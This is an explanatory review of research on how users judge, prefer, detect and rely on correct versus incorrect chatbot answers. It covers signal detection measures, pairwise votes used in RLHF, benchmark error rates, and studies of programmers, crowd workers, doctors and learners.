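# How users judge and choose between correct and incorrect AI-generated answers

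## What studies measure: correctness, preference, detection and reliance

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to reply to almost any prompt. Its replies read fluently whether or not they are correct, so users have to decide whether to believe an answer, check it, use it or ask for another. Research on that decision comes partly from psychologists, who had long studied how people take advice from one another, and partly from computer scientists and AI companies. The companies have a direct stake in this research because they train later models on people's judgements of answers, so a user's mistake can affect those models.

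### Four questions about one answer

News reports about unreliable chatbots tend not to distinguish four questions: whether an answer is right, whether the person prefers it to another answer, whether the person notices when it is wrong, and whether the person acts on it.

Researchers use *correctness* to mean whether an answer is right by a standard independent of the person judging it, such as an answer key, a suite of software tests or an expert's check. *Preference* is which of two or more answers a person says is better, for whatever reason. *Error detection* means recognising that a wrong answer is wrong. *Reliance* means acting on the output, such as by copying a figure into a spreadsheet or taking a pill it recommends.

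Correctness, preference, detection and reliance can diverge, even for one person. Suppose someone asks two chatbots when a tax return is due. The first gives the wrong date in a friendly, well-organised guide to filing, and the second gives the right date in a single line. The person votes for the first because the guide is useful, but notices that its date differs from the one in a letter from the tax office, and files by the letter. The vote counts as a win for a wrong answer, even though the person detected the error and didn't rely on it. A neighbour without the letter might vote for the second chatbot because it is brief, but doubt its date and miss the deadline.

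### Accepting and rejecting

Setting preference aside, a user can accept or reject an answer that is either right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes. The table shows these outcomes for a hypothetical user who reads 100 answers, 80 of them right, and accepts 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer is right | 72 | 8 (underreliance) | 80 |
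| Answer is wrong | 14 (overreliance) | 6 (error caught) | 20 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

Overreliance is following AI output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure reliance, uses the term "appropriate reliance" only for people who avoid both, which requires telling good advice from bad. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that people judge correct or follow, here 14 of 20, or 70%.

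The same 14 errors look much less serious as a share of the 86 answers the user accepts, at 16%. Someone who accepted everything without reading it would end up with 20% wrong. Checking therefore lowers the share of wrong answers by only four percentage points, and the user rejects eight correct answers in the process. It also slightly reduces the number of right decisions, from 80 for someone who never checks to 78 for this user (72 correct answers accepted and 6 wrong ones rejected).

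In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice from an AI system that combines several kinds of data, the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of all trials, including 20.8% where its advice was correct and 9.7% where it was wrong. They followed wrong advice in the other 15.3% of trials, which gives a false acceptance rate of about 61%. Participants were right to follow or override the AI in roughly 64% of trials, and would have been right in 75% if they had always followed it.

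Published rates of overreliance differ widely, partly because studies divide by different totals. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrower definition, which counts overreliance only when a person first decides correctly, then sees wrong advice and switches. It excludes people who had no idea and copied a wrong answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with two AIs on hand, uses a definition of this kind. The AIs misled the teams in 1.7% of the cases where the humans had started out correct, and the teams missed 3.9% of the chances to get help. The 1.7% can't be compared directly with the 61%, because the 61% is a share of all wrong advice, while the 1.7% is a share of all questions people had already got right, including any on which the AIs were also right.

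### Sensitivity and response bias

A user who accepts most wrong answers may be unable to tell them from right ones, or may accept nearly every answer. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that each answer raises some amount of suspicion in the reader, who rejects the answer when suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong answers raise more suspicion on average, but the ranges for right and wrong answers overlap. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. *Response bias* is where the reader sets the threshold.

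*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, applies the standard formulas to checking. A "hit" there is an error caught, and a "false alarm" is a true statement that the checker wrongly changes. With H for the hit rate, FA for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve:

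d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The invented user rejects 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. That gives d′ = −0.52 − (−1.28), or about 0.76, and a threshold c of about 0.90. A d′ of zero would mean that the user rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate. A user with a d′ of 2 and a neutral threshold (c = 0) would reject 84% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones. The invented user therefore has a limited ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, and leans heavily towards accepting answers.

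If the same user moved to a neutral threshold without getting better at spotting errors, they would accept about 59 answers, of which 7 (12%) would be wrong. They would also reject 28 correct ones. An instruction to be more careful can have this effect, and a study that reported only the drop in false acceptance would make the change look like a gain in skill.

A similar change, in the opposite direction, occurred in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Between two of its interface conditions, the share of correct advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Under the formulas, d′ barely changes (from about 0.31 to 0.38), and most of the difference is a shift towards acceptance. The paper's own analysis also found that richer interfaces did not help people distinguish good advice from bad.

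The best threshold for rejecting an answer depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives it as a ratio: the odds that a statement is true, multiplied by the stakes of accepting true statements and divided by the stakes of catching errors. With 80 right answers to 20 wrong ones and equal stakes, a reader should reject an answer only when the evidence favours "wrong" by at least four to one. The hypothetical user rejects at about two to one, which is why checking leads to a net loss of two correct decisions. If missing an error is twice as bad as rejecting a correct answer, the user's threshold is about right. If it is ten times as bad, the user is far too lenient, which the paper calls over-reliance.

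Accepting a wrong answer often does more harm than rejecting a correct one. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) looks at ASHAs, India's community health workers. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and colleagues, so at worst the chatbot hasn't helped, but one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose.

If a document contains five planted errors and someone catches all five, H is 1 and d′ is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, which turns 5 out of 5 into 5.5 out of 6. A d′ based on a handful of errors is still very noisy, so estimating one person's sensitivity takes several such documents.

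### One answer or two

In some studies, participants see a single answer and mark it right or wrong, state how confident they are, or decide whether to use it. Much of this work borrows the judge-advisor framework from psychology. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a "judge" who receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. If the judge answers both before and after seeing the advice, researchers can distinguish people the AI persuaded from people who already agreed with it. Researchers fix the correct answer in advance, either by choosing questions with known answers or by planting errors in an otherwise true text. Other studies compare the scores of people working with AI to those of people working alone. This comparison is useful to an employer, but a high average score can hide a good deal of overreliance.

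The other main design is the pairwise comparison, in which someone sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. It can measure how well people recognize correct answers only if an answer key, a test suite or an expert has already marked one answer right and the other wrong. The score is then how often people pick the right answer, and random guessing would average 50%. Without those marks, the votes measure only preference, as is always the case for requests that have no correct answer, such as a poem or a holiday plan.

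One advantage of pairs is that users cannot accept both answers, so a general tendency to accept answers does not affect the result. Under the standard assumptions, the hypothetical user with a d′ of 0.76 would pick the correct answer in about 70% of pairs, but only if they choose the answer that seems more likely to be true. Users are usually asked which answer is *better*, and they may decide that based on layout or tone.

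### From votes to trained models

Pairwise votes matter beyond research because developers use them to train language models, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes two or more answers to a prompt, and an annotator, a person recruited to compare or rate outputs, picks the one they prefer. The developer uses a large number of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer, commonly with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns wins and losses into scores. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This basic loop doesn't check answers against an answer key, so the reward model learns to favor correct answers only to the extent that annotators noticed correctness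 and let it decide their votes.

### How often current chatbots are wrong

A model has no single error rate, even within one month. Tests of difficult factual recall give the clearest figures. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 economically relevant topics. In October 2026 their company, Artificial Analysis, released a harder version without the questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), with 79% of questions answered correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores refusals, is 67, so it answered about 12% of questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the rest.

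The same benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct. For Claude Fable 5.2, the rate is around 57% (12 out of 21). Reading this as "wrong more than half the time" would overstate the model's error rate nearly fivefold. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best score, 4%, meaning that when it lacks the right answer, it hardly ever gives a wrong one.

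Results vary widely in tests on everyday subjects. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reported that major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a test of four popular chatbots using 3,136 prompts about news and consumer topics. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained at least one factual error.

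Chatbots do better when a study defines errors narrowly, such as counting only repeated misinformation. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reported a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in which chatbots mostly debunked false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports on a test that put the same questions to chatbots every day for ten weeks. In the 22 questions it analysed, none of the models repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive civic topics, but several presented outdated rules as current, or the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

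Error rates also depend on whether a study counts claims or responses, and on which conversations it samples. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, published at the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, 12.7% of the older o3 model's individual claims were wrong, but 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major wrong claim. For GPT-5's reasoning version, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for OpenAI's newer flagship, tests factual accuracy on conversations that users had flagged for errors, and warns that the resulting error rates should be far higher than in ordinary use.

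Probably the most quoted figure is 45%, from EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 news answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. It is the share of answers with at least one "significant" issue of any type, meaning one that EBU and BBC think could materially mislead the user. Sourcing issues were the most common type, affecting 31% of answers. They include giving no source at all, so an answer could be entirely true and still count towards the 45%. Significant accuracy issues affected 20%. People often repeat the 45% as a rate of false answers. For example, Tsimitakis (2025), in *AI Assistants Threaten News Integrity and Public Trust, Major Study Finds*, wrote that 45% of answers contained accuracy issues.

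Gemini raised the total because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with at most 24% for any other assistant. Rates of significant accuracy problems were similar across all four assistants, at 18% to 22%. Results also varied widely by question. Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The answers date from May and June 2025, several model generations ago.

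## Choosing between a right and a wrong answer side by side

If two chatbots give different dates for a tax deadline, at least one of them is wrong. Someone who sees both answers gets a warning that someone who sees only one doesn't, and can look for where the answers differ. People still often pick the wrong one, and how often seems to depend on what they know and how easily they can check.

### Programmers comparing ChatGPT with Stack Overflow

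*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with those on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The study used the free version of ChatGPT from 2023, which ran on GPT-3.5, so the error rates it found are out of date. Its findings on how people chose between the answers should stay relevant for longer.

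The researchers first took 517 questions, a mix of popular and obscure, old and new, and checked ChatGPT's answers sentence by sentence against the accepted human answers, documentation and other online sources. They judged 52% of the answers incorrect. The standard was strict, since one false statement or faulty piece of code was enough. Most often, the incorrect answers got a concept in the question wrong.

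They then gave eight of the questions to 11 students and one software engineer, all with programming experience. For each question, participants saw ChatGPT's answer and the human answer in the same format and in random order. They rated both for correctness and other qualities, and said which they preferred. They could run the code and search the web, but they couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or enter it into ChatGPT. They had 20 minutes and could skip unfamiliar topics, so most didn't finish, and the study produced 56 rated pairs.

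Participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong. They did not recognize 39% of the incorrect answers as wrong.

The 77% applies only to the 35% of comparisons that ChatGPT won, so users chose a wrong ChatGPT answer in about 27% of all comparisons. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions (62.5%) incorrectly. If users had ignored correctness, about 62.5% of the ChatGPT answers they chose would have been wrong. That is 12 or 13 of the roughly 20 comparisons ChatGPT won, compared with about 15 in the study. A difference of two or three choices is too small to rule out chance.

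The results in the table are estimates that assume wrong answers made up the same share of the 56 rated pairs as of the eight questions. The counts are approximate, partly because the published percentages don't convert to whole numbers of pairs.

| | Preferred ChatGPT | Preferred human answer | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT was wrong | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| ChatGPT was right | 4 | 17 | 21 |
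| Total | 19 | 37 | 56 |

On this estimate, people preferred the human answer to a wrong ChatGPT answer about 57% of the time. That is not far above chance, even though they could run the code. The estimate also depends on which questions people skipped, which Kabir and colleagues don't report. If less than 54% of the rated pairs included a wrong ChatGPT answer, people preferred the wrong answer in more than half of those pairs.

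The 65% doesn't measure how well people recognise correct answers either. When ChatGPT was right, participants usually had two correct answers to choose from and still seem to have favoured the human one, perhaps because they found human answers more concise. They also correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT 81% of the time, so their opinion of ChatGPT may have affected their choices.

### Planted errors and better-informed judges

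An experiment can avoid the uncertainty about base rates by planting the errors. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, including a correct version, one with a single minor error and one with several major errors. They edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 hadn't made the errors they wanted. In one example, the version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for dealing with stress. The judges were 377 crowd workers in the United States and 20 "experts", who were selected for having a master's degree from an English-speaking country rather than for knowing the subject.

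Wu and Aji report the results as Elo scores, a chess rating in which the gap between two scores gives the expected result of a match. The scores imply that crowd workers would favour the correct answer over the one with several major errors about 59% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The figure for the graduates is 83%, although it is based on only 200 comparisons across all the versions. When the wrong answer had a single minor error, such as an invented name or a wrong number, both groups were close to guessing, at 52% and 54%. The crowd workers also rated a full-length answer with major errors above a correct answer half as long.

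Judges with relevant training can do much better. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, took 70 real questions about medication sent to a German hospital's drug information centre. Three doctors compared the centre's answers with ChatGPT 3.5's, without being told which was which, and preferred the centre's in 97% to 100% of cases. One had only a year of professional experience. But all three co-wrote the paper, and they judged correctness themselves rather than using an independent answer key. The chatbot's answers were also much worse in general. The least experienced doctor gave them a median of 2 out of 5 for quality of information, against 5 for the centre's, so a doctor could have rejected many of them without finding a specific false statement.

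People can also do fairly well without training if they have something to check against. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on when AI assistants should ask questions, annotators compared pairs of conversations with the relevant background text in front of them. They rated the two conversations equally good in 39 of the 96 pairs. In the other 57, they chose the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times, or 72%. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 82%, and a language model rather than an expert assigned the scores. Leaving out the ties also makes the annotators look more accurate, since they picked the more correct answer in only 43% of all 96 comparisons.

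Users can also check software by trying it. *WebCraftBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-built web applications, compares people's choices between two applications with automated test scores. The choices matched the scores in 168 of 197 pairs, or 85%. Other annotators had already reviewed and corrected the votes, so the agreement is probably higher than it would be for ordinary users' votes. Among the 50 pairs with the largest score differences, the only mismatch came from a rater who preferred a polished-looking application that crashed when someone used its main function over a plainer one that worked.

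### Preferring a known falsehood

Participants in these studies had to find the errors themselves. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) instead told people which statements were false. They ran four experiments with 300 participants in total.

In one experiment, participants chose between an answer whose false statements were visibly marked and the same kind of answer without marks. They preferred the unmarked version in 223 of 370 choices, or 60% (the abstract gives 61%). In another, they chose between a confident falsehood and an admission that the model didn't know, and preferred the falsehood in 247 of 355 choices, or about 70% (the abstract gives 69%). The abstract describes these figures as percentages of users, but they are percentages of choices, and each participant made about five choices.

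Neither experiment offered a correct answer, so neither figure shows that people would choose a falsehood over the truth. The 61% measures how people prefer errors to be presented, and some of them may simply have found the marks distracting. The 69% comes from comparing false answers with no answer at all.

The other two experiments repeated these choices, but after each one, participants had to judge whether statements were true. Mistakes brought a 30-second penalty. This check came too late to help with the pair they had just seen, but it gave them a reason to want reliable information in the next one.

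| Choice | Without truth check | With truth check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmarked falsehood over marked falsehood | 60% (223 of 370) | 51% (192 of 375) |
| Confident falsehood over admission of ignorance | 70% (247 of 355) | 68% (273 of 400) |

Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues describe the preferences as falling slightly but remaining high. That fits the preference for confident falsehoods, which the check barely changed. But the preference for unmarked answers fell to 51%, which is indistinguishable from an even split. People seem to have minded the marks less once errors meant losing time, but they still disliked being told that the model didn't know. A 30-second penalty is much less serious than a missed tax deadline or a wrong dose.

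Patients may also accept less accurate information to get something else they want. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, a study of consultations before surgery, reports that patients, when asked to choose, preferred a human doctor with poorer information to an AI chatbot with better information but no doctor. However, the question printed with the results labels the two options the other way round, so this finding needs some caution.

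Users can reasonably care about things other than correctness. A programmer who asks for code in a particular style may have little use for working code that ignores the request. *SWE-IF* (2025) tested 31 language models on whether their code worked and whether it followed instructions about matters such as style. The two measures combined predicted human preference substantially better than either did alone.

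### Choices in open-ended conversations

Researchers picked the questions in these experiments. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) looked at conversations in which people chose their own topics. It used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people in 75 countries described how they wanted AI to behave, then talked to language models and chose between responses. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49%.

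The researchers fact-checked a random sample of 50 conversations, spending up to 30 minutes on each claim. Only 12 responses contained factual claims. Most of the rest concerned recommendations, such as recipes or cities to visit, emotional matters, or general questions about politics and morals. Nine of the 12 contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes.

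Two cases show that this kind of choice happens, but not how common it is, especially as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't say how often users had a more accurate option to pick. The errors were also hard to spot. They included numbers that were slightly off, invented books attributed to real authors, and false statistics that even reputable sources repeat.

The small number of factual claims may matter more than the two bad choices. If most conversations resemble these, most preference votes have little to do with factual correctness, and studies that use an answer key describe only a minority of votes. That minority could still be important, because two of the mistakes concerned health.

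### Three reasons for choosing a wrong answer

A person who chooses a wrong answer may not have noticed the error. They may have noticed it but cared more about something else, such as a clear explanation or a friendly tone. Or they may dispute the facts and believe the answer is right. Showing the person a correction could distinguish these cases. Someone who had missed the error would probably accept the correction and might change their vote. Someone who cared more about something else would learn nothing new, and someone who disputed the facts would reject the correction.

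When someone votes for a flawed answer, the vote alone doesn't show whether they missed the errors or noticed them and preferred the answer for other reasons. Wu and Aji ran a second version of their experiment in which judges rated accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. If the crowd workers had noticed the errors, their accuracy ratings should have shown it. But they gave short correct answers nearly the same accuracy score (963) as short answers with several major errors (955). Most of them had apparently missed the errors or hadn't tried to find any.

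Kabir and colleagues also asked about correctness and preference separately. Their participants missed the errors in 39% of the incorrect answers and, by the estimate above, preferred about 43% of the incorrect answers. The paper doesn't report how many incorrect answers fell into both groups, and a person can miss an error in an answer they reject anyway, so these figures don't establish that people preferred wrong answers because they missed the errors.

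Interviews after the study suggest that participants missed errors. Ten of the 12 participants named correctness as a main factor in their preferences, and seven said that ChatGPT's logical, thorough or readable explanations had led them to believe wrong answers. Six blamed their lack of expertise, although the researchers found no significant relationship between familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors in it.

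People's explanations of their own choices can be unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen a response that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other response, which said that Lucifer *is* a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

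Some participants who didn't report a swap still gave reasons that matched their original choice, so not every explanation was invented. The programmers in the Stack Overflow study had spent several minutes on each pair and discussed their real choices with the interviewer. Their accounts are therefore probably more trustworthy than those in Wu's experiment, but still weaker evidence than a correctness rating made before the choice.

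*Fool Me, Fool Me* gives the clearest evidence that people can value something other than correctness, because its participants knew which statements were false. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use, where nobody labels the errors.

Researchers can identify disputes about facts only if they know what people believed beforehand. In one such dispute, from the conversations that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked, a user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and regarded the correct replies as propaganda. Pointing out an error would not help in a case like this, because the user and the fact-checker disagree about which answer is wrong.

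Two experiments on AI debate measured people's prior beliefs directly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants answered before and after reading a debate in which two AIs each defended one of the statements. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. When participants instead questioned a single AI that argued for either the true or the false statement, accuracy didn't improve (51% before and 49% after).

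People could therefore correct many of their initial mistakes, at least when they saw arguments on both sides. About 42% of the final answers were still wrong, and the overall accuracy doesn't show whether the participants who gave them missed the flaw in the false argument or understood the true argument and rejected it. The topics were obscure, so most participants probably didn't feel strongly about them.

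*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used a more contentious subject, claims about COVID-19, and recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views. Both groups judged the claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser, so even people with sceptical views don't always hold on to a wrong answer.

Separating the three reasons requires recording what people believed beforehand, which answer they preferred, and which they thought was more accurate. None of these studies recorded all of this. Their results show that each reason occurs, but not how much each contributes to ordinary preference votes. The votes alone don't show whether a user rejected a correct answer as propaganda or overlooked an invented book title.

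## Whether people can tell that an answer is wrong

Asking people directly whether a single answer is correct avoids having to interpret votes. Results range from barely better than guessing to around 70% of errors caught, and seem to depend heavily on the kind of error.

### People's confidence and the model's confidence

The most detailed study of confidence is *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. It compares people's estimates of how likely an answer is to be right with the probability the model assigns to that answer. The study used models that are now old. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

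A language model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to 100%. The model's confidence was the rescaled probability of the letter it chose. For trivia, the model wrote a short answer, and the researchers then asked it whether that answer was true or false. Its confidence was the probability of "true". Chatbot users don't normally see these numbers.

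The 301 participants, all in the United States, each judged 40 answers. They saw the question and the model's explanation of its answer, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. In the first experiment, they saw the models' default explanations.

Steyvers and colleagues used two measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) shows how far confidence is from actual accuracy. It sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the differences, giving larger groups more weight:

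ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose someone is 90% sure of each of 30 answers, of which 18 (60%) are right, and 50% sure of each of another ten, of which five are right. Their confidence is off by 0.30 for the first group and by nothing for the second. The first group makes up three quarters of the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.75 × 0.30, or about 0.23. The calibration gap is the difference between people's ECE and the model's.

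The other measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The discrimination gap is the difference between the model's AUC and people's.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o (small) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECE, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
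| ECE, people, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE, people, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC, model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, people, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC, people, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, people's AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was about 0.59 or 0.60 for all three models. Under the usual assumptions, that corresponds to a d′ between 0.3 and 0.4, about half that of the hypothetical user who rejected 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The models' own probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better than people did.

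The calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM2, mostly because people were too confident. It was only 0.02 for the trivia questions, but the two errors behind it were similar in size and partly opposite in direction, since the model was somewhat underconfident while people still tended to be overconfident.

Some of the overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They included more hard questions than usual to get a spread of model confidence. GPT-4o got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so someone with a realistic idea of its general accuracy would have looked overconfident. This matters less for the AUC, which depends only on how people rank the answers.

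### Longer explanations and more honest ones

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34.

People were more confident when the model expressed more certainty and when its explanation was longer. They apparently treated length as a sign of accuracy, but longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the analysis favoured no real difference between the two.

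The researchers then used existing ratings to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, keeping only the ratings where it did. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as a match for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" for up to 75%, and "sure" for anything higher. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, as the table shows.

The researchers chose those cut-offs to get good results from the same data, so the results slightly overstate how well the method works. But for GPT-3.5, the AUC still averaged 0.649 and the ECE 0.203 across all the cut-offs they tried, both better than with default explanations. In another experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less certain, and the results were similar.

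Matched wording conveys the model's own estimate of whether its answer is right, so it helps only as far as that estimate is accurate. It doesn't make people better at finding errors themselves. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also had to answer the questions, and matched wording didn't make their answers more accurate. They knew when to doubt the model but didn't have a better answer. Across these experiments, when people rejected the model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the answer they rejected was right 39% of the time.

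### Medical answers that doctors doubted

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested laypeople on answers that physicians had graded. The answers came from GPT-3, which is older than ChatGPT, so their error rate is only of historical interest. *NEJM AI* published the paper a year later as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

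The researchers took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer questions from the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians marked each AI answer as accurate, maybe accurate or inaccurate. Of the AI answers, 56% went into a high-accuracy group and 44% into a low-accuracy group. The participants then rated a selection of the answers without knowing whether a doctor or GPT-3 had written them.

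| Ratings by 96 laypeople | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness (out of 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Completeness (out of 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |

If every low-accuracy answer counts as wrong, the false acceptance rate is 87%. Sensitivity (d′) is about 0.5 and the response threshold (c) is about 1.4, so participants accepted almost everything and only weakly distinguished worse answers from better ones. They had little information to judge by, since the answers averaged fewer than 50 words and participants were imagining themselves as the patient rather than asking about their own health.

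Answers in the "low accuracy" group weren't always wrong, though, since three votes of "maybe" and one of "yes" were enough to put an answer there. The grades themselves may also be unreliable. Three of the four physicians later graded the human doctors' answers too, knowing which answers came from the AI, and rated the AI's as significantly less accurate. Six other physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference. Some answers in the low-accuracy group might therefore have passed a blind review, and the true false acceptance rate could be higher or lower than 87%.

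The doctors' low ratings probably owe something to their writing. Participants said they understood the doctors' replies less well than the AI's.

### Whether expertise helps

In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people who rated their knowledge of a topic highly judged GPT-3.5's answers about as well as everyone else did (AUC 0.600 against 0.579, weak evidence of any difference). Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between programmers' familiarity with a topic and the errors they overlooked. Both studies relied on people's own assessments of their knowledge. The typical participant in the first study expected to get only 30% to 45% of the questions right, so even the more confident group probably contained few experts.

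Studies that recruit professionals give more varied results. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft included a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who used the draft removed these false details, and the least experienced of the six left them in. This is a single error and a tiny sample, but physicians can catch this kind of error by comparing the draft with what happened to the patient.

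Physicians did much worse in an experiment on messages to patients, summarised in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and planted factual errors or harmful omissions in four of the drafts. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. Medical Economics reported that 19 of the 20 sent at least one reply containing an error. Some may have noticed a problem and left it uncorrected, so these figures may overstate how many errors went unnoticed.

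Education experts who reviewed AI assessments of teaching videos did better than the laypeople in the medical study. In *EduPanel* (2026), they caught only 44% of planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of correct assessments, a d′ of about 1.1.

Other studies suggest that experts are better at spotting wrong answers, but don't give a usable detection rate. All ten specialists in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) pointed out some kind of incorrect answer about scholarly papers before being told what to look for. Giving them a list of error types didn't lead them to report notably more, but the count doesn't include errors they missed. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), a study of people taking a test with an AI assistant, reports that experts were more likely than others to recognise and ignore information the assistant had made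 up. Experts mostly used the assistant to check answers they already had, while novices used it to learn.

Novices have the most trouble recognizing wrong answers because they often decide whether to check an answer by asking whether it fits what they already believe. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues planted factual errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. The 177 learners could use an online textbook and a search engine, and they could earn a small bonus by reporting problems with a button under every reply. On average, they had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025).

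Results on the practice problems suggest that most learners missed the errors rather than noticing them and not reporting them. Participants who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who encountered none. The gap was larger for people who knew less about statistics. People who had used chatbots less reported fewer errors.

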